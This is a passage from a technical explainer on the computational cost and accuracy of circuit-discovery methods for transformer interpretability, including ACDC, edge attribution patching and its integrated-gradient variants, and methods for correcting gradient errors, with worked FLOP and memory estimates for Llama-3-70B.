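| Two-layer attention-only model | 0:28 min, 1.54 GB | 0:09 min, 0.99 GB | 0:06 min, 1.21 GB |

On GPT-2, PAHQ reduced time by 79% and memory by 32%. Accuracy scores fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.96 on indirect objects, from 0.91 to 0.87 on comparing numbers and from 0.95 to 0.89 on Python documentation. Conmy and colleagues had reported 0.87 for ordinary ACDC on the indirect-object task, so the two set-ups differ, and the comparison within Wang and colleagues' experiments is more reliable than their absolute scores. At 4 bits, the indirect-object score fell to 0.61, even with the tested head in 32 bits.

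The main tests used GPT-2 Small and the two smaller models. An appendix extends the method to GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL, testing edges in batches of six, five and four. The resulting circuits had KL divergences of 0.85, 0.93 and 0.88, close to the 0.79 that ordinary ACDC reached on GPT-2 Small, while circuits from EAP, the gradient method, had divergences between 3.2 and 3.9. Wang and colleagues did not have the resources to run ordinary ACDC on these larger models, and they report neither running times nor circuit sizes for them. The reduced precision seems to still work at 1.5 billion parameters, but how much it saves at that size is unknown.

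The saving would probably be smaller on a model like Llama-3-70B. The 80% figure compares PAHQ with a 32-bit search, but researchers usually run models of that size in 16 bits, as the estimates above assume. PAHQ also does not reduce the number of tests. Wang and colleagues say that it makes searching moderately larger models more practical but does not solve the problem for the largest ones.

### Whether a better search could exist

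ACDC uses its compute on a greedy search that doesn't guarantee finding the smallest circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* whether any efficient algorithm could guarantee finding it. They studied MLP networks with single neurons as the units and classified a series of circuit-finding problems by difficulty.

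An algorithm is efficient here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. No efficient algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution.

| Question about the network | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
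|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include at least one from every circuit that works alone? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Which circuit works alone and has at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Polynomial time | Open |

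Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. To confirm that a circuit always matches the network, a checker has to show that no possible input is a counterexample. A circuit that passes every test on a set of prompts may still fail on others, which Adolfi and colleagues use to explain why some circuits that looked faithful later turned out not to be.

Finding a small circuit is still hard when the network is shallow or the circuit is very small. Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small, because the explosive growth in running time depends only on that quantity. Adolfi and colleagues considered several such quantities, including depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and the size of the circuit. They proved that none of these is enough, under another standard but unproved assumption. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can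 guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and ruled out several kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail occasionally.

The problem in the table's last row is easy because it requires only a working circuit with at least one neuron it cannot lose. The method starts with the full network, which reproduces its own output, and removes neurons in any order until none are left. If the empty network gives a different output, a single removal must have broken the behaviour. The circuit just before that removal works, but it needs the neuron that was removed next. Repeatedly halving the range of removals finds such a point very quickly. Applied to the 39.7 million edges of Llama-3-70B, this search would need about 26 tests. But the resulting circuit could still contain millions of useless edges, because the method shows only that one edge is necessary.

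Adolfi and colleagues call these circuits quasi-minimal and argue that ACDC is well suited to finding them. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard versions in general. It tests every edge, which usually removes far more edges than the halving trick would. But it tests each edge only once, and an edge that was necessary when tested can become removable after later changes.

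These worst-case results show that no efficient algorithm works on every network, but they don't establish that the search is hard on a particular trained model. Training might produce networks that are regular or redundant enough for a simple search to work well. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They cite circuits that turned out to be unfaithful or larger than necessary. That evidence is hard to interpret because a poor circuit could result from either a weak search method or a hard problem.

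The proofs also concern neurons in MLPs, and some use networks with binary inputs and outputs. Because transformers contain MLPs, the proofs apply to neuron-level searches in transformers. But ACDC normally tests edges between whole components and accepts a small divergence from the model's output. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether accepting an approximate output would make the problem easier. They also point out that NP-complete problems can be translated into logical satisfiability problems, which programs often solve well in practice even though the worst case is hard. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies the related problem of automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

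## Scoring all edges at once with gradients

ACDC measures an edge's effect by running the model with that edge patched. Gradient methods run the model unpatched and estimate the effect from the gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to small changes in the model's activations. One set of runs provides the gradients for every edge. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this approximation for activations in general. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) turned it into a circuit-finding method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

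### The EAP score

The input of component $j$ is a sum, $r_j$, with one term $z_i$ for each earlier component $i$. Patching the edge from $i$ to $j$ replaces $z_i$ with its value from the corrupted run, $\tilde{z}_i$, in that sum only. The input therefore moves from $r_j$ to $r_j + (\tilde{z}_i - z_i)$. Let $L$ be the negative of the task score, such as the logit difference, so that a higher $L$ means worse performance. The true effect of the patch is

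$$s_{ij} = L\bigl(r_j + (\tilde{z}_i - z_i)\bigr) - L(r_j)$$

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve with its tangent line at the clean input:

$$s_{ij} \approx (\tilde{z}_i - z_i)^\top \, \nabla_{r_j} L$$

The first factor is the change in the sender's output, and the second is the gradient at the receiver's input. If the residual stream had only two dimensions, a change of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.1) would give a score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.5. The method adds these products over the token positions and averages them over the prompts. The estimate would be exact if $L$ changed linearly between the two inputs, but in a transformer it generally does not.

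The gradient in this formula does not depend on $i$, because all the edges into a component enter the same sum. A small change to any one of them has the same effect as an equal change to the sum. Syed and colleagues use this to show that only one backward pass is needed to score all the edges, since that pass computes the gradient at every component's input.

EAP cannot use KL divergence, the metric Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC. On the clean run, the model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics instead.

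### Two forward passes and one backward pass

The whole procedure takes three passes over each pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every sender's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and subtract, which leaves one difference vector per sender.
3. Run backward from the clean output to get one gradient vector per receiver.

Llama-3-70B has 5,201 senders (the embedding, 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs) and 15,441 receivers (a query, key and value for each head, the MLPs and the output). One difference vector per sender and one gradient vector per receiver, 20,642 vectors in total, are enough to score all 39.7 million edges. If the differences form the rows of one matrix and the gradients the rows of another, multiplying the first by the transpose of the second gives all the scores.

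An ordinary backward pass adds up the gradients from all the heads in a layer, because they share one input. EAP needs each head's gradient separately, so the code has to store them all, which takes more memory but no extra multiplications.

Three passes through Llama-3-70B on the 5,000 tokens from the ACDC estimate take 3 × 2 × 70 billion × 5,000, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which is about four seconds at the speed assumed earlier for an H100. The number of passes is fixed, but EAP also computes a product of two vectors for each edge, and Syed and colleagues count only the passes. In GPT-2 Small these products add only 7% to the FLOPs of the passes. In Llama-3-70B each product takes 2 × 8,192 operations per token, and together they take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, more than the passes. The total is about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 11 seconds of arithmetic, compared with 15,400 hours for testing every edge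 by patching. Loading the model's 140 GB of weights could easily take more than 11 seconds.

Scoring components instead of edges needs far fewer products, since each component has only one score. This makes it practical to use much finer graphs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used gradients to score single MLP neurons as well as whole heads and MLPs, on models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3 4B, has 1,188 heads and MLPs but 350,208 neurons. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, at both levels of detail. Activation patching would have needed about 350 million forward passes per task for Qwen3 4B's neurons alone.

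### Averaging gradients along a path

A single gradient can mislead when the output is flat at the clean input but changes further away. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. They adapted the idea from integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each part of an input matters, and call the result EAP-IG. Text cannot be blended, but token embeddings can. If $e$ and $\tilde{e}$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score with $m$ steps is

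$$s_{ij} \approx (\tilde{z}_i - z_i)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{r_j} L\!\left(\tilde{e} + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - \tilde{e})\right)$$

Each of the m steps in EAP-IG takes one forward and one backward pass. The last step uses the clean prompt itself, so the only additional pass is a forward pass on the corrupted prompt, for a total of 2m + 1. When m = 1, the method is identical to EAP and takes three passes. Hanna and colleagues describe EAP-IG as m times slower than EAP, but the ratio is lower by this count because the corrupted prompt is run only once. Five steps take 11 passes, 3.7 times as many as EAP. For Llama-3-70B and 5,000 tokens, those passes and five rounds of vector products take about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or about 48 seconds on an H100.

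The blended inputs also make the KL divergence usable, because its slope is no longer zero away from the clean prompt.

Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps of integrated gradients on three tasks in GPT-2 Small. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit for comparing years, but three or more gave similar results on all three tasks, and they chose five to leave a margin. Integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 steps. They suggest that one reason fewer were enough is that a clean prompt and its corrupted partner are close together, whereas the method is usually used to compare a photograph with a black image.

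A version that takes even less compute averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts, without any intermediate points. It needs two forward and two backward passes. EAP-IG with five steps gave more faithful circuits than this version on only one of six tasks, subject–verb agreement. For a first look at a very large model, this version seems a reasonable choice.

EAP-IG needs few passes only because all edges share one path. Another variant blends the outputs of components instead of the embeddings. Changing an early component's output changes the inputs of all later ones, so only components that run in parallel can share a pass, and each block of the model needs its own run of the procedure. Llama-3-70B has 161 such blocks, counting the embedding, so five steps would take about 800 forward and backward passes. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, this slower variant gave circuits of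 about the same quality as EAP-IG. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) put the compute for ordinary integrated gradients, with a separate path for each component, at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

### Measured times

Wu and Barez timed EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The times are averages per question and include evaluating the circuit. Wu and Barez name an A100 for their ACDC timing but do not say which processor they used for EAP-IG.

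| Integration steps | Seconds per question |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 27.9 |
| 500 | 120.2 |
| 1,000 | 237.5 |

The times fit a fixed overhead of about 3 seconds plus 0.23 seconds per step. At five steps, the overhead therefore takes up most of the time. A step on a prompt of about 100 tokens takes roughly 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, so the processor averaged about 2 × 10¹² operations per second. That is close to the speed implied by the same researchers' ACDC run on GPT-2 Large, and well under 1% of what a modern data-centre GPU can do. Gradient methods need far fewer passes than ACDC, but they use the hardware just as inefficiently when they process one short prompt at a time.

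Using 1,000 steps did not produce better circuits for these questions. Wu and Barez got better circuits by repeating the scoring on paraphrases of the question, building a circuit from each set of scores and keeping the most faithful one. With 20 integration steps, this took 25.4 seconds for one paraphrase, 66.0 seconds for four and 132.0 seconds for nine.

### Memory

With so little computation, memory becomes the limit. As with ACDC, saving every sender's full-width output in Llama-3-70B takes 5,201 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 85 MB, per token. Saving a full-width gradient for every receiver takes 253 MB per token, because there are about three times as many receivers as senders.

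EAP doesn't need all 5,000 tokens in memory at once. Scores from different prompts simply add up, so the code can process a small batch, add its scores to a running total and discard everything else. The total for 39.7 million edges takes only 159 MB at 32 bits. What memory limits is the size of a batch and the length of a single prompt:

| Stored for Llama-3-70B at 16 bits | Per token | 64-token prompt | 4,000-token prompt |
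|---|---|---|---|
| Sender outputs, all at full width | 85 MB | 5.5 GB | 341 GB |
| Sender outputs, heads kept narrow | 2.6 MB | 0.17 GB | 11 GB |
| Gradients of all receivers | 253 MB | 16 GB | 1,012 GB |
| Gradients of one layer's receivers | 3.2 MB | 0.20 GB | 13 GB |
| Intermediate results for the backward pass | 26 MB | 1.7 GB | 105 GB |
| The same, with one checkpoint per layer | 1.3 MB | 0.08 GB | 5.2 GB |

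These amounts are in addition to the weights, which leave only 20 GB free on two 80 GB GPUs. A single 64-token prompt would not fit at full width with all gradients stored.

#### Keeping head outputs narrow

As in the ACDC estimate, the code can save a head's 128-number result, $n_i$, before the output matrix $W_i$ expands it to 8,192 numbers. Substituting $z_i = W_i n_i$ into the EAP score gives

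$$(\tilde{z}_i - z_i)^\top g_j = \bigl(W_i(\tilde{n}_i - n_i)\bigr)^\top g_j = (\tilde{n}_i - n_i)^\top \bigl(W_i^\top g_j\bigr)$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient at the receiver's input. Instead of expanding the saved result again, the code can therefore project the gradient back through the head's output matrix. The score is unchanged apart from rounding.

A layer's 64 narrow outputs contain 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers in total, as many as one full-width vector. The head outputs therefore take up the space of 80 full-width vectors, one per layer. With 80 more for the MLPs and one for the embedding, the total falls from 5,201 vectors to 161, a 32-fold reduction.

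Component scores need no extra computation for the projection, because the backward pass already computes it. For edge scores, every receiver has its own gradient, and projecting each one through every earlier head would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for 5,000 tokens, or 14 minutes on an H100. The code can avoid most of this work by multiplying in the other order. It rebuilds the full-width outputs of one layer's heads from the narrow ones, multiplies them by the gradients of a later layer's receivers, and then discards them. Each rebuilt output is reused for all 193 receivers in that layer, so the extra work falls to about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or four seconds. The temporary copy takes about 1 MB per token.

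*Edge attribution patching*, the code that Syed and colleagues released in 2023, is built for smaller models. It attaches hooks (functions that intercept activations) to all senders and receivers. Its experiment class turns off both options for moving saved activations to main memory, so they stay on the GPU. This suits the repository's tasks, which use GPT-2 Small and a four-layer model. Even at full width, GPT-2 Small's 157 senders take only 0.24 MB per token at 16 bits, or 1.2 GB for 5,000 tokens. Llama-3-70B would need about 350 times as much.

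#### Accumulating scores during the backward pass

The backward pass starts at the last layer and works towards the input. When it reaches a layer, the differences of all earlier senders are already in memory from the forward passes, so the code can immediately multiply them by that layer's gradients, add the results to the score table and free the gradients before moving on. Memory then holds the gradients for only one layer's receivers at a time, which take 3.2 MB per token instead of 253 MB.

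This works for EAP-IG too. Multiplying the gradients by the difference at each step and averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the gradients first, so the code doesn't have to store gradients between steps. However, it does have to repeat the vector products at every step.

#### Gradient checkpointing

Checkpointing reduces the memory for the model's own intermediate results. If the code stores only the residual stream at the start of each layer and recomputes the rest, this memory falls from 26 MB to 1.3 MB per token, plus about 0.3 MB for the layer being recomputed. Recomputation adds roughly one forward pass, so EAP takes four passes instead of three. With narrow head outputs, accumulated scores and checkpointing, the 5,000-token workload would take about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 16 seconds of arithmetic on an H100.

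#### Splitting the model across GPUs

Llama-3-70B has to be spread over several GPUs. If one GPU holds the first 40 layers and another holds the last 40, many edges have their sender on the first and their receiver on the second. Moving the senders' differences to the second GPU transfers much less data than moving the receivers' gradients to the first. The narrow outputs of the first 40 layers take 1.3 MB per token, while the gradients of the last 40 would take 126 MB. The second GPU can then score every edge into its own layers during its part of the backward pass, and the first GPU scores the rest.

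With this arrangement, one GPU is idle while the other computes, unless the code keeps several batches in progress. Splitting each layer's heads between the GPUs keeps both in use, but they must exchange results at every layer.

#### Gradients for the weights

All these savings assume that the backward pass computes gradients only for activations. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Spectral Circuit Analysis, which uses weight gradients instead. It averages them over paraphrases of each prompt and looks for directions that many prompts share, so it doesn't need corrupted prompts. The paper tests the method on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Computing weight gradients as well as activation gradients doubles the FLOPs of the backward pass, and the method needs gradients for most of the model's weights for each prompt. For Llama-3-70B, these would take up more than 100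 GB per prompt, though they wouldn't all have to be in memory at once because the method analyzes each layer's attention and MLP blocks separately.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn the scores into a circuit is to sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top n. Using the absolute value keeps edges that push the model away from the right answer, which are also part of how it behaves.

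The highest-scoring edges may not form a connected circuit. A head can have a high-scoring edge to the output but no selected edge into it, in which case its whole input is corrupted and it contributes nothing useful. Researchers prune such heads along with their edges, which can disconnect other heads that then have to be pruned too. On subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that pruning removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, but left 807 edges when 1,000 were selected.

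Hanna and colleagues reduce the problem by building the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they take the unused edges that lead into components already in the circuit and add the one with the highest absolute score, along with the component it comes from. They compare this to Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths. Every component they add has a route to the output, although some may still lack an input. They think finding the best connected circuit exactly is probably NP-hard.

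Wu and Barez timed both approaches on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 386,713 edges:

| Edges in the circuit | Keeping the top edges | Dijkstra-like search |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | under 0.1 s | 23.9 s |
| 100,000 | under 0.1 s | 274.8 s |
| 300,000 | under 0.1 s | 729.9 s |

Building the largest circuit took more than 12 minutes, compared with 9.5 seconds for scoring and evaluating with 20 steps. The search adds edges at about 2.4 milliseconds each, which is slow for essentially a lookup. Much of this time is probably avoidable, because the search as written gathers all the candidate edges again at every step. A priority queue, a data structure that keeps its largest entry ready, would take in each edge only once, when its receiver joins the circuit. For this model, that would require several million comparisons, which would take about a second in ordinary compiled code.

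It's less clear that the connected search is worth having. Hanna and colleagues chose it because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the top edges, but Wu and Barez found little difference on three tasks in GPT-2 Small and used the faster method in their experiments.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used integer linear programming to choose the edges. A solver looks for the set of at most n edges with the highest total score in which every component of the circuit has a selected edge in and a selected edge out. This method, combined with a rule that reserves part of the circuit for edges with positive scores, brought circuits closer to the full model in four of six combinations of model and task. The gains were small. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the average gap between circuit and model fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The solver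 scales poorly with the number of edges, and the largest model tested had 2 billion parameters.

In early tests, the solver found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the step-by-step search did, but the circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores do not match the edges' real importance closely enough for better selection to help.

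They also looked for unstable scores by repeating EAP-IG on ten random resamples of the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores changed sign between samples. A score is an average over prompts, so code that saves each prompt's scores can resample them without running the model again. Rerunning the model for each resample would take ten times the compute. For Llama-3-8B and 1,000 prompts, the saved scores would take 6.4 GB at 32 bits each.

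When scoring takes this little compute, checking the circuits can take longer than finding them. When Hanna and colleagues moved to GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, they saved compute by leaving out the comparison with activation patching and measuring faithfulness on only 100 examples per task. They note that EAP and EAP-IG did not make these cuts necessary.

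## Errors in gradient scores and the price of correcting them

EAP's linear estimate can be far from the true effect of a patch. Zhang and Wang tested plain gradient scores on the five attention heads with the largest effects in Llama-3.1-8B. The average error was 20% of the range of true effects on the indirect-object task and 53% on completing factual statements.

### Saturated attention

An attention head uses softmax to turn its scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *AtP\** (2024) that when only one token's key changes, that token's weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. There the gradient is close to zero, even if the weight changes a lot further along the curve.

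Suppose a head's attention to a name is σ(s), where s is the lead of that name's score over the other tokens, and full attention to the name adds 3 to the logit difference. On the clean prompt s is 8, so the weight is 0.9997. Patching in the corrupted key lowers s to −2 and the weight to 0.1192. The true effect is

$$3\,[\sigma(-2) - \sigma(8)] = 3\,(0.1192 - 0.9997) = -2.64$$

The gradient estimate multiplies the slope at the clean point by the change in s:

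$$3\,\sigma(8)\,[1 - \sigma(8)] \times (-10) = 0.0010 \times (-10) = -0.010$$

The estimate is about 260 times too small. A search that ranked edges by this score would probably discard one of the most important edges in the circuit.

### Curvature, cancellation and compensation

The activation functions in MLPs are also nonlinear, which causes errors in gradient scores. In Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35% when they patched the input to a neuron's activation function, but only 6% when they patched its output. Scoring neurons after the activation function therefore avoids most of this error without extra computation.

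Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in gradient scores comes from the rest of the network rather than the activation function. Their evidence is that a correction based on the activation function's curvature made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. But the correction they describe, ½f″(z)δ² for an input z that changes by δ, leaves out the gradient at the neuron's output. By the chain rule, the activation function's share of the error is ½f″(z)δ² times that gradient. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about where the error comes from.

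Layer normalisation adds curvature because it divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the whole stream. Larger patches change that number more, so gradient scores have larger errors for patches to the entire residual stream than for patches to a single edge.

Errors also grow when a component has two effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

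Compensation affects exact patching as well as gradient scores. If a head attends to two tokens that carry the same information, lowering its attention to one raises its attention to the other, and the output barely changes. GIM changes the backward pass through softmax to remove this compensation from the gradient. Zhang and Wang found that GIM's scores for single heads were further from exact patching than plain gradient scores were on 12 of 13 tasks. Some gap is expected because patching one head at a time includes the compensation that GIM removes. Heads can also compensate for each other, as GPT-2 Small's backup heads do. Detecting components that replace each other requires changing several at once, as learned-mask methods do.

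### Corrections by price

The table lists the main corrections, ordered roughly from least to most computation. For each correction, it gives the number of passes for one pair of prompts and the estimate in the attention example. The counts assume that all components share the same passes.

| Method | Forward + backward passes | Estimate (true effect −2.64) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 + 1 | −0.01 |
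| RelP | 2 + 1 | −0.01 |
| AtP\*, recomputed softmax | under 4 + 1 | −2.64 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 2 + 2 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 6 + 5 | −2.25 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 6 + 10 | −2.85 |

Integrated gradients work well here because some of the five points fall on the steep part of the curve. But EAP-IG moves every component along the path at the same time, so each edge's score combines the edge's own effect with its interactions with other edges.

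#### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes of the plain method but changes the rules of the backward pass. The name is short for relevance patching and comes from a technique for dividing a network's output among its parts. RelP treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, which removes that source of curvature. For an activation function, it replaces the slope at the current point with the ratio of output to input. Where an MLP multiplies two values that both depend on its input, RelP halves the gradient, because the ordinary rule would count the product twice.

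The ratio rule helps where an activation function is nearly flat. GELU, a common activation function, has a slope of almost zero at an input of −0.75, but its ratio of output to input there is 0.23. If the input rises from −0.75 to 1.25, the output rises by 1.29. The plain gradient predicts almost no change, while RelP, which multiplies the change in input by the ratio, predicts a rise of 0.45.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts. Each cell below gives the correlation for plain gradients, then for RelP.

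| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP improves almost every result without extra passes, but its correlations with the true effects are much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. The highest there, 0.62, accounts for only about 39% of the variation in those effects. RelP also doesn't correct the error in the saturated head, because these experiments used the ordinary gradient through softmax. The optional attention rule wouldn't help either, since it treats the attention weights as constants and would give every key a score of exactly zero.

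Different corrections can lead to very different circuits. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP on the same examples and found an average rank correlation of 0.36 between their component scores. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so in this comparison the choice of approximation affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

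#### AtP\*

AtP\*, from Kramár and colleagues, corrects the error from saturation by recomputing the softmax with each patched query or key, then multiplying the change in attention by the gradient at the attention weights. This is exact in the example because everything after the softmax is linear. Doing it for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

AtP\*'s second fix, for cancellation, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. If two effects cancel, blocking a layer that carries only one of them reveals the other. This takes 80 extra backward passes in Llama-3-70B, or about 40 if the code reuses intermediate results. In tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, the softmax fix accounted for most of the improvement on attention components. The layer-blocking fix helped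 less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

#### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in a component's activation, the estimate becomes

$$\nabla L^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the output and so describes how the gradient itself changes. H would be too large to store for a whole model, but the formula needs only the product Hδ, which the code gets by running a second backward pass through the calculation of the gradient. On an NVIDIA L40S GPU, scoring all components of Pythia-2.8B took 3.1 seconds per prompt with plain gradients and 8.9 seconds with the correction.

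The correction fails in the attention example because the second derivative is also close to zero at the clean point. Dividing the change into K smaller steps and correcting each one solves this, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks with K². The table gives Zhang and Wang's errors for the five heads with the largest effects:

| Model and task | Plain gradient | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
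| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The gains are large on two tasks and small on factual completion. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error.

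In GPT-2 Small, for example, a head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task (0.77), but plain gradients gave it a score of 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised its score to 0.40 and its rank to 12th.

Correcting gradient scores probably takes longer on larger models than it did on Pythia-2.8B. A single product Hδ for all components combines each component's own curvature with its interactions with the others, so isolating one component's curvature takes a separate product. Zhang and Wang's single-step runs on models with 8 billion parameters or more took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. No task had more than 200 prompts, so the longest run took at least eight and a half GPU-minutes per prompt.

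To save compute, Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the doubtful scores. They divide the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate and flag any component or edge with a ratio above 0.3. On GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges, plain EAP took 1.6 seconds and the full correction took 5.8. They estimate that correcting only the flagged 7% would take 1.9 seconds, about 20% more than plain EAP, and that the relative increase would be smaller on Qwen2.5-0.5B. But calculating the ratio requires the second-order term for every edge, which is the work the selective version is meant to avoid. Keeping the increase to 20% would require a way to identify doubtful edges that takes less compute.

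Using the threshold also loses much of the improvement. At a threshold of 0.3, the selective version reduced the median error by 10% on Pythia-410M, 24% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% on Gemma-2-2B. Correcting every attention head reduced it by 72% to 90%.

### Staged search

Another option is to use gradients only to choose which edges to test. A staged search scores every edge with gradients, which takes little compute, then patches the top-ranked edges one at a time. Testing the 10,000 highest-scoring edges of Llama-3-70B on 5,000 tokens would take about four H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier, compared with 15,400 for all the edges.

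Edges whose scores are too high do little harm in this scheme, because the exact test catches them. An edge whose score is too low, like the one in the attention example, never reaches the test. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest a check on the components left off the list. It corrupts random subsets of them and compares the subsets that contain a given component with those that do not. With enough samples, this gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the search could have missed. The check relies on the effects of separate components roughly adding up, so it can miss components that compensate for each other.

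Exact tests also reveal how wrong the gradient scores were, and Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use this to adjust the scores of untested components. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the fact that many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. It works as follows for the MLP neurons of one layer:

1. Score all the neurons with gradients and divide them into eight groups by the size of the score.
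2. Test a small random sample from every group exactly, and take the median error.
3. Spend the rest of the budget of 256 tests on the neurons with the largest scores.
4. Add the median error to the score of every untested neuron.

With equal running time, this gave 17% to 26% lower average error on Gemma-2-9B than testing only the largest scores. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 tests cover 1% of a layer's neurons, the average error was 14% to 18% lower. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the top-ranked neurons, the results got worse in eight of nine settings.

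The time this saves depends on the task. On indirect objects, Guided-AP brought the total error on Gemma-2-9B below 1% of the total effect 7.9 times faster than exact testing alone. On subject–verb agreement, 32 exact tests were enough and took about a third of the time. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not reach the 1% target.

Guided-AP is more useful for estimating the size of effects than for choosing which components to keep in a circuit, where its benefit is smaller than these figures suggest. Adding the same number to every untested score does not change their order, and both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

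### Why a poor estimate makes a circuit look dense

Suppose a mechanism needs 100 edges, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting a gradient score that is far too low. The chance that all 100 get good scores is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If any score is far too low, a circuit built from the top-scoring edges must grow until it includes the lowest-ranked edge the mechanism needs, along with the many useless edges ranked above it. The circuit's size then reflects the worst error in the ranking, and a researcher could easily mistake it for the size of the mechanism.

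By the same arithmetic, repeating the search can help. With ten independent sets of scores, the chance that at least one has no bad errors is about 99%. Wu and Barez use paraphrases for this reason, in a method they call Best-of-N. Scores from paraphrases are not fully independent, so the real gain is smaller than in this example.

Faithfulness here is 1 when the circuit's logit difference matches the model's, and 0 when it is off by at least the full gap between the clean and corrupted prompts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges (0.3% of the total) reached an average faithfulness of 0.4. Plain EAP-IG did not reach that level even with 300,000 edges (19%). On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Best-of-N circuits reached 0.6 with 5,000 edges, while plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000.

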